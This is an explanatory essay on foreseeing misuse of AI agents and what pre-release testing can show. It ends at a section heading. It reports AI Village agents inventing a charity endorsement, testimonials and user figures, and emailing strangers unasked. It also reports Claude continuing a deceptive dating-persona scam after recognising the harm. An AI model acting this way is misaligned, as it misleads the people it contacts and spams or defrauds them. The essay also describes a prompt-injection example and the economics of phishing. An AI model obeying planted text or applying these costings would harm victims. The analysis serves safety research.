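# How far misuse of AI agents can be foreseen, and what testing before release can show

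## What do foreseeability, misuse and pre-deployment testing mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each one. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more text, a fragment at a time. The tools are functions the model can call on a computer, such as a web search, a file editor, a calendar or an email account. Companies and individuals use agents to write software, answer customers and handle correspondence. Some tools reach people outside the system, and those that let an agent email a supplier or pay a bill also let it email ten thousand strangers or pay a fraudster.

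Foreseeability is how much of this harm a developer can predict before releasing the agent. Much of the evidence comes from pre-deployment testing, in which the developer or an outside evaluator runs the agent under controlled conditions and records what it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, concludes that such testing cannot anticipate every way a system will fail. How much it can anticipate depends on where the harm comes from and how exact the prediction has to be.

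### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. Turning that text into action takes ordinary software, which engineers call scaffolding. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) describes scaffolding as an interface that feeds prompts to the model and converts its output into a form other systems can use.

Suppose a user asks an assistant with an email account and a payment card to book a hotel in Leeds for Tuesday, for under £100. The scaffolding passes the model this request, a list of the available tools and the format for calling each one. The model writes a call to the search tool. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, which already contains the request and the first call. The model then writes another call, perhaps to open one hotel's booking page. This cycle repeats until the model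 has called the payment tool and received the confirmation. It then writes a closing message to the user instead of another call, which ends the loop. One complete attempt, from the instruction to the last action, is a run. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

Developers can limit an agent's loop with pauses for human feedback and a maximum number of steps, both mentioned in *Building effective agents* (2024), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The guide also distinguishes workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance and the model fills them in, from agents, in which the model chooses each next step. Agents are therefore harder to predict. A developer can map every path through a workflow, but for an agent can list only the tools, not the orders in which the model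 may combine them or the words it will put in an email. Errors can also compound because the model reads its own earlier output as part of the record, so a wrong date in the second step may still affect the twentieth.

### Outbound tools

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes tools as the main way a model's reasoning leads to actions in the world. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts tools by what they do: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something. Outbound tools, such as those for email, phone calls, posting and payment, are action tools that affect people or accounts outside the system. A tool that edits a file on the user's own computer is an action tool, but not an outbound one.

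The difference between a chatbot and an agent is clearest when the model makes a mistake. If a chatbot writes a false or abusive message, a person still has to copy, address and send it, and may decide not to. If an agent writes the same message in a call to its email tool, the message reaches someone's inbox a second later. Toner and colleagues point out that purely digital actions can hurt people badly, as any victim of cybercrime or online harassment knows. Many of these actions are also hard to undo. A hotel may accept a cancellation, but an agent cannot take back an email that the recipient has read.

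Stein argues that the underlying model determines an agent's tendency towards misaligned behaviour (behaviour its users did not intend), while the tools determine whether that tendency can lead to a harmful action. An agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its user, but it cannot itself act on the deception. The list of tools is therefore a good place to start a forecast. The list is less useful when it includes a tool as general as a web browser, because the agent can use the browser to reach webmail or a shop's checkout even if the developer supplied no email or payment tool.

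### Deliberate misuse, hijacking and unintended harm

Suppose a developer publicly releases the assistant that has the email account and the payment card, and users start one million runs a month. Some of those runs will go badly, for quite different reasons.

Deliberate misuse is harm that the person directing the agent intends. For example, a user might tell the agent to write to several hundred pensioners in the name of their bank, asking each to confirm an account number.

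In hijacking, which security researchers also call indirect prompt injection, a third party steers the agent through text it reads, such as an email or a web page. For example, an innocent user might ask the assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message, from a stranger, contains a paragraph instructing any AI system that opens it to buy gift cards and send the codes to a certain address. The model receives both the user's request and the stranger's paragraph as text, and nothing guarantees that it will treat only the user's request as an instruction.

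Unintended harm is harm that an agent causes while pursuing an innocent goal, without anyone wanting it. For example, a shopkeeper might ask an agent to chase unpaid invoices, and the agent might misread the ledger and threaten legal action against customers who paid weeks ago.

Misuse, attacks and mistakes can look alike from the outside. Five hundred unwanted emails may go out because the user is a spammer, because a web page contained planted instructions, or because the model took "let people know about the sale" to mean everyone in the address book. Writers also classify these cases differently. Stein counts the manipulation of agents by criminals as misuse, whereas Bengio and colleagues discuss it alongside malfunctions, in a box that sets it apart from unintended failures. *AgentDoG* (2026), which proposes a framework for diagnosing risks in agents, sorts them by where they enter the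 system. It includes a route that the example leaves out, planted instructions in the description of a tool, which the model also reads. Some cases fit more than one category. A fake shop that fools the assistant exactly as it would fool a person is partly an attack and partly a mistake.

It is still useful to keep the categories apart because a tester has to look for them in different ways. To find out whether the assistant will help with a scam, the tester asks it to. To find out whether a stranger can hijack it, the tester gives it a harmless task and plants hostile text where it will read it. To find unintended harm, the tester gives it harmless tasks with nothing planted and carefully checks what it did. The frequency of each also depends on different facts. The number of scams depends on how many criminals sign up, and the number of hijackings depends on how many attackers think the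 attempt is worthwhile. Both groups can change their methods once the product is out, while an ordinary user, such as a shopkeeper with a messy ledger, has no motive to do so.

### Why the same input can give different results

A language model produces text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. For each position, the model computes the probability of every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives it as the unsurprising reason why a chatbot gives different answers when asked the same question several times.

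An agent's actions can vary between runs, as well as its wording. For example, if a user asks an agent to deal with an angry customer, the model might, after reading the customer's email, have a 97 per cent chance of saving a draft reply, a 2.9 per cent chance of asking the user a question, and a 0.1 per cent chance of sending a reply at once. About one run in a thousand would then send something the user has not seen. Chance variation also accumulates over a long run of thousands of tokens, since a different word in an early search can bring back different results and lead to a different decision. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) notes that an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, which is why testers repeat each task and report the share of attempts that succeed.

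Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, but Anthropic's developer documentation says that identical inputs may still produce different outputs. One cause is that providers' computers process many requests together, and the size of the batch can alter tiny rounding errors, which occasionally changes which token is most probable.

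Even if the model were perfectly repeatable, tests could still miss a failure. The assistant handles a different inbox in every run, and it might fail every time on some combination of messages that no tester tried.

### Forecasts in kind, in rate and in the single case

A harm is foreseeable in kind if someone can say before release that this type of harm will occur. For example, anyone who has used email can predict, without running a test, that some users will try to send scams with the assistant in a million runs a month.

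Misuse of an AI agent is foreseeable in kind if someone can describe it in advance, and foreseeable in rate if they can also say how often it will occur. The usual measure is the failure rate, the share of runs that show a defined harmful behaviour. If an assistant completes a million runs a month, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 100 harmful runs a month, and a rate of one in a million would produce about one. The forecast in kind is the same in both cases, so it doesn't help the developer decide whether the product needs a person to answer complaints or should not have a payment card at all.

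A failure rate depends on what counts as a failure, which somebody has to decide. A sales email that misleads without stating anything false, for instance, could be counted either way. Some studies also measure single responses instead of whole runs, and the two rates can differ a good deal. If a run contains 20 responses, each with a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the chance for the run is about one in 50,000, or 20 bad runs a month for the assistant. The rate also depends on the mix of users and tasks, so a figure from a pilot among accountants may not hold after release to the general public.

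Foreseeing a single harm means saying which run will produce it. Suppose the developer knows that the failure rate is exactly one in 100,000 and expects a million runs next month. About ten of them should be harmful, perhaps seven or thirteen, but nobody can say in advance which. Life insurers can similarly estimate how many 60-year-old policyholders will die this year, but have very little idea which ones. Better information helps somewhat. A run in which the assistant opens mail from strangers is more exposed to hijacking than one in which it adds a dentist's appointment to a calendar. But even full knowledge of the inputs would leave some uncertainty, because the model's outputs are sampled at random and the same run, started again, might do no harm.

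People can also fail to predict what kinds of harm will occur. According to Bengio and colleagues, even developers often cannot anticipate specific ways in which their models will fail. Testers don't count a harm that nobody has thought of, so a test report will omit it rather than list it with a count of zero.

Disputes over whether a harm was "predictable" often mix these levels. If a developer says no one could have known the assistant would defraud this particular customer, and a critic says everybody knew it would defraud somebody, both may be right, because the developer is talking about a single case and the critic about a kind of harm. Courts have their own tests for which level matters.

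### Testing before release, and the decision it serves

In an automated evaluation, the agent attempts a fixed set of tasks, and a program, another model or a person grades each attempt. In red-teaming, people or programs look for weaknesses by trying to make the system do harm. A sandbox test puts the agent in a closed environment with simulated or isolated tools, so that its emails reach nobody and it can't spend real money. In a deployment simulation, the developer replays past user conversations with an unreleased model to estimate how often it will misbehave after release. Testers can combine these methods, for example by red-teaming an agent inside a sandbox.

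Whatever its form, the grader should check what happened, not only what the agent reports. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. For the email-and-payment assistant, the outcome is in the sent folder and on the card statement. Anthropic also points out that a test of an agent covers the model and its scaffolding working together. Clean results for the model alone are therefore weak evidence of how the assistant will behave when it has a card.

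Testing can show which kinds of failure are possible and give some evidence of how often they will happen, but no test can predict a particular incident. Red-teaming mostly shows what is possible, because one successful attack proves that a failure can happen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the method as effective at identifying vulnerabilities but acknowledges that red teams sometimes miss them. Red-teaming is weak evidence of how often failures will happen, because people who are trying to break a product don't behave like its customers. Repeated runs on realistic tasks are better evidence of frequency, though a thousand runs without a failure don't rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000.

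Someone then has to decide whether to release the agent. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) argues that a red-team report does not settle this, because it leaves open whether the risk is acceptable, whether mitigations exist and whether anyone can enforce the conditions of release. Risk also depends on how much damage failures do, as well as how often they happen. An agent that sends ten rude emails a month has the same failure rate as one that empties ten bank accounts a month, but it does far less harm. The person deciding needs to know what kinds of failure the testers found, how often each is likely to happen and with what margin of error, how much damage each would do, and whether safeguards around the agent, such as a spending limit, still work when the agent fails.

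Developers and regulators sometimes ask for all this in the form of a safety case, which Bengio and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given operational context. The argument applies only to that context. For example, an argument that an assistant is safe when it only drafts emails for a user to approve does not show that it is safe when it sends them without approval.

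## Which deliberate misuses could be predicted from an agent's tools, and did they happen?

If an agent has an email account, some users will try to send spam and phishing messages with it, and if it can handle money, some will try fraud. Phishing messages are meant to trick people into clicking a harmful link, revealing a password or paying, often by posing as a bank or an employer. Researchers had published predictions like these by the end of 2024. Since then, AI companies have described criminals using their models for phishing, romance scams and trading stolen cards.

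The predictions were right about the kinds of harm but less accurate about how it would be carried out. In most of the publicly reported scams, the model wrote the messages, while people or the criminals' own software sent them and collected the money.

### The argument from tools to harms

Spammers and fraudsters used email, telephones and online payments long before language models existed, so a developer who gives an agent one of these tools can predict some deliberate misuse from the motives of existing criminals.

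The work of tailoring a message to each target has limited attackers. Sending one identical message to a million people costs very little, even without AI. Spear phishing, in which the attacker writes a message for one person, is more convincing, but someone has to find out where the target works and what she cares about, then write something she will believe. An agent with a search tool and an email tool can do all of this for a few cents.

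*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports that most models declined when asked outright for a phishing email, but that simple rewording got past most of these refusals. It also notes that a good phishing email and a legitimate one may differ only in the sender's intentions, so stricter refusals would also block honest users. If people want to do something harmful, a tool makes it easy, and safeguards cannot reliably identify them, some of them will do it.

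Heiding and colleagues also modelled the economics. In slightly simplified form, an email is worth sending when

m × p × q > w × t + C

Here m is the money that a successful fraud brings in, p is the chance that the recipient clicks, and q is the chance that a click leads to a payment. On the cost side, w is the hourly wage the criminal gives up, t is the time spent on the email in hours, and C is the cost of computing and sending. The researchers set m at $136, based on an industry estimate. They set q at 2.35 per cent, a middle value from legitimate online marketing, because they found no credible figure for fraud.

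With a click rate of 54 per cent, each email brings in about $1.73 on average. A person who spends half an hour on one, and could earn $5.47 an hour elsewhere (the average wage in Russia), gives up $2.74 and so loses about a dollar. An email produced with an AI system takes one minute of a person's time and five cents of other costs, so it costs 14 cents in all and makes a profit of nearly $1.60. The two emails are equally persuasive in this example, and only the saving in human time makes the second one profitable. This calculation leaves out the work of turning a click into money, so it overstates the profit from both methods.

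This reasoning predicts only the kind of misuse. It also overlooks the tools a criminal already has, which matters for the cases below. A criminal already has an email account and can paste in text written by a chatbot with no tools. Removing the email tool slows the crime but does not prevent it, and a developer who looks only at the tool list may wrongly conclude that a model without outbound tools is useless to a fraudster.

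### The cost of a thousand personalised emails

To find out how much time the AI system saved, Heiding and colleagues did the same work by hand for four targets. Research took an average of 23 minutes and 27 seconds per target, and writing took another 10 minutes and 10 seconds. The automated system did both for about four cents. Having a person check and edit the system's work added 2 minutes and 41 seconds per message. For a thousand emails, at the two wages in their model, the figures are roughly as follows.

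| Who does the work | Human time | Cost at the US wage ($34.55 an hour) | Cost at the Russian wage ($5.47 an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person researches and writes every email | 560 hours | $19,400 | $3,100 |
| The AI system drafts, a person checks and edits | 45 hours | $1,600 | $280 |
| The AI system does everything | none | $40 | $40 |

Four targets is a very small sample, and researchers are probably slower at this than practised criminals. But even if a criminal worked four times as fast as the researchers, a thousand handmade emails at the Russian wage would still cost about $770, or 19 times as much as the automated ones.

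The table leaves out the cost of building the system, which Heiding and colleagues put at 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. With that included, the first thousand automated emails cost about as much as handmade ones at the US wage, and over five times as much as handmade ones at the Russian wage. The system pays for itself after roughly 830 emails at the US wage and 5,300 at the Russian wage. Such automation therefore suits large operations, or anyone who can rent a system somebody else has built.

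Personalised phishing was already cheap before agents were common. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) estimated that an attacker using a language model would pay 25 cents for an ordinary phishing attempt and 34 cents for a fully automated personalised one. A nine-cent difference would give an attacker little reason to send the ordinary version.

### Phishing experiments on real recipients

Cheap phishing messages matter only if people fall for them. Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at and around universities, offering each a $5 gift card or a donation. The participants expected targeted marketing emails and learned only afterwards that the study was about phishing. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups.

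In the group that received an ordinary scam email, 12 per cent clicked the link. The rate was 54 per cent both for emails written by human experts and for emails that the AI system researched, wrote and sent on its own, each tested on a separate group. In a fourth group, where a person could correct the system's work before it was sent, 56 per cent clicked. The system searched the web for each target, usually stopping after two to five sources, and compiled a profile, which the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write the message. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases.

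The researchers conclude that the AI performed on par with human experts, but the evidence is weak. Each group had about 25 members, so the true rate for the automated emails could plausibly be from 35 to 71 per cent. The comparison was also uneven, because the AI tailored an email to each person while the human experts wrote a single email, about an interdisciplinary research project, for their whole group.

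*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, run on about 7,700 people at a university as part of its phishing-awareness training. The researchers' software started with only a list of email addresses. It searched the web for each address, extracted information about that person from the first five results, and used it to write a personalized message. The researchers used only freely downloadable models on their own computers and avoided elaborate prompting because they wanted a conservative estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

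Generic emails had a click rate of 3.9 per cent, AI-personalised ones 10.0 per cent, and hand-personalised ones 24.2 per cent. The AI-personalised emails did better than generic ones written by either a person or a model, so the gain seems to have come from the personal details rather than fluent prose. Each personalised email cost about three cents.

The click rate for AI-personalised emails was more than five times as high in one study as in the other. The smaller study used a stronger model, and its participants had signed up to receive emails, whereas the larger one reached people during their normal work. Either difference could explain much of the gap. A forecast of the university's click rate based on the earlier experiment would have been badly wrong, even though both teams tested the same crime on similar people.

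The prediction still seems to hold, even though the larger study also found that people were much better at personalising emails than the software was. When its click rates are put into the earlier formula, only the automated emails make a profit. An automated email with a click rate of 10 per cent brings in 32 cents and costs 14 cents. A handmade email with a click rate of 24.2 per cent brings in 77 cents but costs $2.74 in labour.

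The number of people harmed also depends on how well their email is filtered. Heiding and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a filter. It flagged 97.25 per cent of 363 phishing emails and passed all 18 legitimate ones, though 18 is too few to show how often it would block real mail. A good filter in wide use would lower p for every attacker, but a list of an agent's tools does not show whether the recipients have one.

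### What 177,000 agent tools can do

Stein counted the tools that developers have published for agents using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Developers publish these tools in MCP "servers", small programs that each contain one or more tools.

Stein searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, unrated entries, documentation and servers with no clearly defined tools left 19,388 servers containing 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model then classified each tool as a perception, reasoning or action tool. Fourteen people with machine-learning degrees checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model on 81 per cent.

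Action tools made up 36 per cent of the total, but their share of downloads rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. These figures do not measure the potential for spam or fraud, because the census does not separately count the action tools that can contact strangers.

The census singles out payments. The number of servers able to execute them grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, about 8 per cent of all the servers in the census. This is a share of servers, not of individual tools or of use. It also underestimates how many servers let an agent move money, since an agent can pay through a general-purpose tool such as a browser. General-purpose servers accounted for half of downloads by the end of the period, up from 41 per cent.

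Downloads are a rough guide to use. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download records, and a download shows only that someone installed a server, since an agent may never have called its tools. The people who install from these sources are mostly software developers. A census like this is more useful for early warning. Someone published an unofficial tool for Google Calendar in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its assistant and eight months before OpenAI built one into ChatGPT. Watching public tools may give forecasters some months' notice of what ordinary agents will be able to do, but not of how many criminals will want to use them.

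### The forecasts made by 2024

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* predicted in 2023 that attackers would "inevitably" use language models to run larger and more sophisticated phishing campaigns. Heiding and colleagues note that in October 2024 the White House called for better evaluations of whether AI models could carry out phishing and other cyberattacks.

The forecast most directly about agents came from a May 2024 workshop that Toner and colleagues wrote up. They listed scams that trick victims into transferring money among the existing misuses of AI. They expected agents to automate schemes that people had run by hand, making such crimes easier to commit and increasing their scale. They also warned that abundant cheap agent labour could expand scam campaigns, and that people with little technical skill might become able to carry out cyberattacks.

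The agents of the time could do almost none of this. At the workshop, participants asked one to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. A safety test would have found that agent very bad at fraud. The forecasters predicted misuse better than such a test would have because they reasoned from what the tools would allow and what criminals wanted, and assumed that the models would improve.

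But these forecasts all predicted only the kind of misuse, and none gave a number of victims or a date. A prediction that a crime will become easier and more frequent is hard to prove wrong if it includes no figures.

### What the companies found

Much of the recorded misuse is what forecasters had led people to expect. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT mainly to translate, write messages and produce social-media posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) includes a group that posed as law firms and offered to recover money lost in earlier frauds. The group used ChatGPT mostly to translate, but also to make fake membership cards for a bar association. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a Cambodian network that switched between investment,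 romance and gambling scams and police impersonation. These are all old crimes, and the model saved the criminals time on writing.

There is also evidence that barriers to misuse fell, as predicted. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a Telegram chatbot marketed to romance scammers. It had more than 10,000 monthly users and helped them write warm, fluent messages in languages they did not speak well. Users of such a bot also don't have to build their own system, since thousands of them share one developer's work. In another case, a criminal used MCP, the standard in Stein's census, to connect Claude to data stolen from people's computers and used it to build profiles of the victims. A third actor used Claude to maintain a shop that checked and resold stolen payment cards.

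The forecasts less clearly anticipated the scale of one later case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that an app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Users paid to keep the conversation going. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, at least 25,000 people who talked with them, and about 2.36 million messages. At 30 seconds per message, the studio would have needed about 250 full-time human typists.

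These personas replied without anyone approving each message. But the studio had fixed the order of stages in each conversation, and in that respect they were closer to a workflow than to an agent. Anthropic says the operation used no new technique for misusing a model and describes it as related to the earlier romance-scam bot.

The studio's use of human workers was less predictable. It mixed real people in with the personas, roughly one to every three, to make video calls and follow users on social media. The software ran most of the relationships, and the studio paid people to provide occasional proof that someone was real. In the usual picture of automated fraud, by contrast, machines do the routine work and people make the important decisions.

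Claude stayed in character in almost every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing within a single conversation revealed the deception or the charges. In a few cases, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning and continued anyway. A developer trying to predict this misuse from Claude's tools would have found only the ability to chat, with no email account or payment card, because the studio's apps delivered the messages and took the money. Refusal tests that show a model one conversation at a time could easily miss this misuse too.

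The payment part of the prediction has mostly come true, but in a different way from the one predicted. In the scams described here, the victims moved the money themselves, by bank transfer, cryptocurrency or in-app purchases, so the criminals did not need an agent that could pay. Stein cites cases in which criminals got agents to send away cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, but these were hijackings, because the agents belonged to other people. So far, the evidence here that payment tools expose their owners to theft is clearer than the evidence that they help fraudsters.

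At least one large fraud would have been hard to predict from an agent's email or payment tools. Anthropic found North Korean operatives using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies to earn money for the state. Many appeared unable to do basic technical work or write a professional message without it. They exploited Claude's ordinary competence at office work, which is what developers are trying to build. A forecaster could have predicted this crime, but only by thinking about who might want to pass as a programmer.

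### Why published cases cannot give a rate

Counting these cases would not reliably show a trend. Anthropic warns that its cases are the most notable and novel activity it found, not typical misuse. A company also sees only what happens on its own models, detects only some of the misuse there, and publishes only some of what it detects.

A company that describes ten scam networks in its yearly report could publish the same report whether there were 40 networks or 200,000. There were 40 if it found 20 and its detectors catch half of all such networks, and 200,000 if it found 2,000 and its detectors catch one in a hundred.

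OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024, or about two a month. That figure measures an investigations team's output, which depends partly on chance. The July 2026 investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, and the discovery of the romance-scam bot began with one from an independent researcher.

Threat reports also reflect which subjects a company chooses to cover. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), its threat report for June, covers two propaganda campaigns and no scams, but this doesn't mean that fraud stopped that spring. No company's figures include criminals who run downloadable models on their own machines, as Czybik's team did to imitate a cautious attacker.

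Even the figures for a single case are uncertain. In its February report, OpenAI estimates that the dating scam group was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month, but its main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and it could not verify their claims. Anthropic's count of 2.36 million messages written by the personas is more reliable because the messages passed through its own model, but it doesn't measure how much anyone lost.

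One published figure resembles a rate, but it cannot show what share of ChatGPT use is criminal. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them, and that the protective uses number in the millions each month. Taken at face value, that would mean about a million or more criminal uses a month. But OpenAI did not explain what counts as one use, so a scammer who asks for 50 translations might count once or 50 times. It also gave no total for all ChatGPT use alongside the estimate, which a share would require.

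### Faster old schemes, or growing autonomy?

OpenAI says that most of the scams it disrupted added AI to existing methods, and that the scammers used it mainly for scale and efficiency. In February 2026 it added that AI-generated content did not seem to determine which operations succeeded. In the dating scam, for instance, targeted advertising appears to have been a key factor.

Anthropic, by contrast, writes that AI's role in cyber operations (break-ins to computer systems) has become "increasingly autonomous", and that AI carried out or coordinated the work directly in most of the operations it describes. It does not make this claim about scams. In one operation, a group with apparent links to Russian intelligence had AI workflows prepare and send phishing emails and watch for results, while the human operator mainly adjusted the workflows. People still chose the targets and reviewed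 what the agents had stolen. A year earlier, Anthropic had described an extortionist who let Claude decide which data to take from victims and work out how much ransom to demand, in a campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations.

Most of the disagreement disappears once break-ins and scams are considered separately. A break-in consists of technical steps on computers, and an agent can see at once whether a step has worked and try again if it hasn't. A scam depends on a victim's trust over days or weeks, and often on a voice, a face and a bank account in somebody's name. Anthropic's own large scam case was an old scheme with no new technique, which fits OpenAI's description well.

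Even so, "efficiency" understates the effect of such a large fall in cost. Czybik's team cite an industry study in which spear phishing made up only 0.1 per cent of phishing emails but was linked to 66 per cent of data breaches. If personal messages have been rare because they took half an hour each, a price of three or four cents should make them common and bring them to people on whom no criminal would have spent half an hour. Unlike the forecasts of 2024, this prediction could turn out to be wrong, because it concerns a rate. Email providers could check it by measuring whether the 0.1 per cent is rising.

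There are also some signs that scams are becoming more autonomous. In February 2026 OpenAI thought it unusual that the dating scam combined an automated chatbot with workers typing prompts by hand. Two months later the Chinese studio's personas were talking with tens of thousands of people. These two cases were chosen because they were striking, so they cannot establish a trend, but they show that a criminal business can now automate its conversations with people.

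Other criminal businesses may have less reason to replace workers with agents. The Cambodian network that OpenAI described in July was still advertising for "chatters", with flights, meals and visas included. Its members also kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some of their conversations mentioned escape attempts and people trafficked into the work. In the formula, w is the wage the criminal pays for labour. An operation that holds its workers captive pays very little for their time, so it saves less by replacing them with an agent than it would if it paid a free worker's wage.

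## Can an agent send spam or mislead people when nobody asked it to?

An agent can send unwanted and false messages even when no criminal directs it and no attacker has hijacked it. The fullest record comes from AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage in which agents built on several companies' models pursue shared goals in public. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Gmail account, and they share a group chat. In autumn 2025, agents trying to reduce poverty told charities that another charity had endorsed the agents' website, when that charity had turned them down. About a month later, agents trying to be kind sent so many thank-you emails that recipients complained of spam.

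### Three hundred emails in two weeks

Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that over two weeks in autumn, four agents running on Claude models (Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 4.5) tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

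The organisers had asked the agents to "reduce global poverty as much as you can". Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks whether a person qualifies for benefits, and all four Claude agents began promoting it to charities. Only Heifer International replied. Two of its staff wrote back, one to Opus 4.1 and the other to Sonnet 4.5, and both declined.

Opus 4.1 read Heifer's reply correctly. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer must have reviewed the tool because it had "engaged with our outreach", which did not follow. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof".

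The claim grew as the agents repeated it. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable. It also told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested how fast the pages loaded, although an agent running on OpenAI's o3 had done that test. Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and added one or two more charities that were supposedly signing up. By the end, Opus 4.1 was describing the tool as one Heifer had validated and was "deploying globally".

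The error spread partly through the agents' notes. According to the AI Village FAQ, the software prompts each agent about every 40 actions to write down notes to keep. The agent then starts a new session with little beyond those notes, and it has to shorten them when they grow too long. A false sentence in the notes therefore reappears in every later session, often without the email or message that would correct it.

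Opus 4.1 told charities about the endorsement even though its notes contained both Heifer's refusal and Sonnet 4.5's "social proof", so forgetting does not explain what it did. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' written reasoning, and suggests that the models held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

The agents also made false claims when they had no earlier mistake to repeat. Their next goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game, and they emailed journalists and podcast hosts about it. Most agents wrote accurate emails at first and started inventing things after five to ten. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers already used the game in class, and Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials and user numbers. Before inventing the numbers, Sonnet 3.7 reasoned only that it needed "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which promotional emails usually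 include.

### The thank-you emails of December

On 22 December 2025 the organisers gave the agents a new goal of doing random acts of kindness. In a message reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), they asked the agents to do "as many (and as wonderful!)" acts as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

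The agents mostly sent emails. On the first day Haiku 4.5 sent 24 thank-you messages and a newer model, Opus 4.5, sent 11. Over the week the agents sent hundreds, largely to software developers and teachers. (These figures come from a summary that a Claude model wrote, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes.)

Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed one of these emails from the project's logs. On Christmas Day, Opus 4.5 picked out Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the UTF-8 standard for encoding text. It found his address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a change he had made to Go's code, which reveals the author's email address. It typed the recipient, subject and body in separate sessions, leaving itself a note each time about what remained. It sent the message about six minutes after its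 first note about him.

It then checked that it had clicked the send button, that Gmail had displayed "Message sent", and that its sent folder had gone from 58 to 59 emails, so it declared the act of kindness complete. It had already thanked Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, who created other programming languages, and was considering three more people.

Pike had confirmed nothing, so the act did not count under the organisers' rule. He was furious and said so publicly. Van Rossum replied to the agents, "Stop", and the developer Dan Abramov told them that spamming people was not a kindness. AI Digest's summary mentions one confirmed positive response in the first four days, from a woman with a chair-caning business.

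### When the organisers told the agents to stop

On 26 December, the day after the email to Pike, the organisers told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. Tekofsky's article about the autumn emails is dated 21 November, but it now contains a line saying that the organisers "have since instructed" the agents not to do this. That line could mislead readers into thinking that the December emails broke an existing rule.

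Willison updated his article of 26 December with a reply from Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village. Binksmith wrote that the organisers had changed the agents' prompt "for today's run", and that in retrospect they should probably have changed it when the agents began emailing organisations about poverty.

One entry in the AI Digest summary seems to put the new policy a day earlier. According to that entry, Opus 4.5 found the complaints from Abramov and van Rossum at 18:10 on 25 December and remarked that they supported Binksmith's new policy. But according to the logs, Opus 4.5 emailed van Rossum at 18:28 that day, so it probably found the complaints on 26 December, ten minutes after the time the summary gives for the new policy.

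The agents stopped emailing and began preparing contributions to other people's software projects, and 37 minutes later Binksmith had to extend the rule to forbid those too.

### Did the November record make December foreseeable?

Someone who had read the November article and the December goal could have predicted that the agents would send unsolicited email. The organisers had already watched agents with Gmail accounts and an open-ended goal write to strangers in bulk, and the November article described it. They then gave agents with the same accounts a goal that rewarded a large number of acts towards "a variety of different humans".

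The organisers seem to have missed this because they were looking at whether the agents tell the truth, which is the subject of the November article. The email to Pike was accurate about his career, so a check for false statements would not have caught it. Willison argues that the article missed the point. In his view, everyone expects agents to make mistakes, and the fault lay in letting them email strangers without human review.

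The number of people affected was harder to predict. The November article originally described the invented addresses as lucky protection for the public. By December, Opus 4.5 had a reliable way to find real addresses, which weakened that protection. A forecast based on the few dozen emails delivered in autumn would therefore have been much too low. Binksmith also wrote that people reacted more negatively than the organisers would have predicted. Nobody could have known that Pike would receive an email on Christmas Day, because the agent chose him during the run.

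### The attack on a software maintainer

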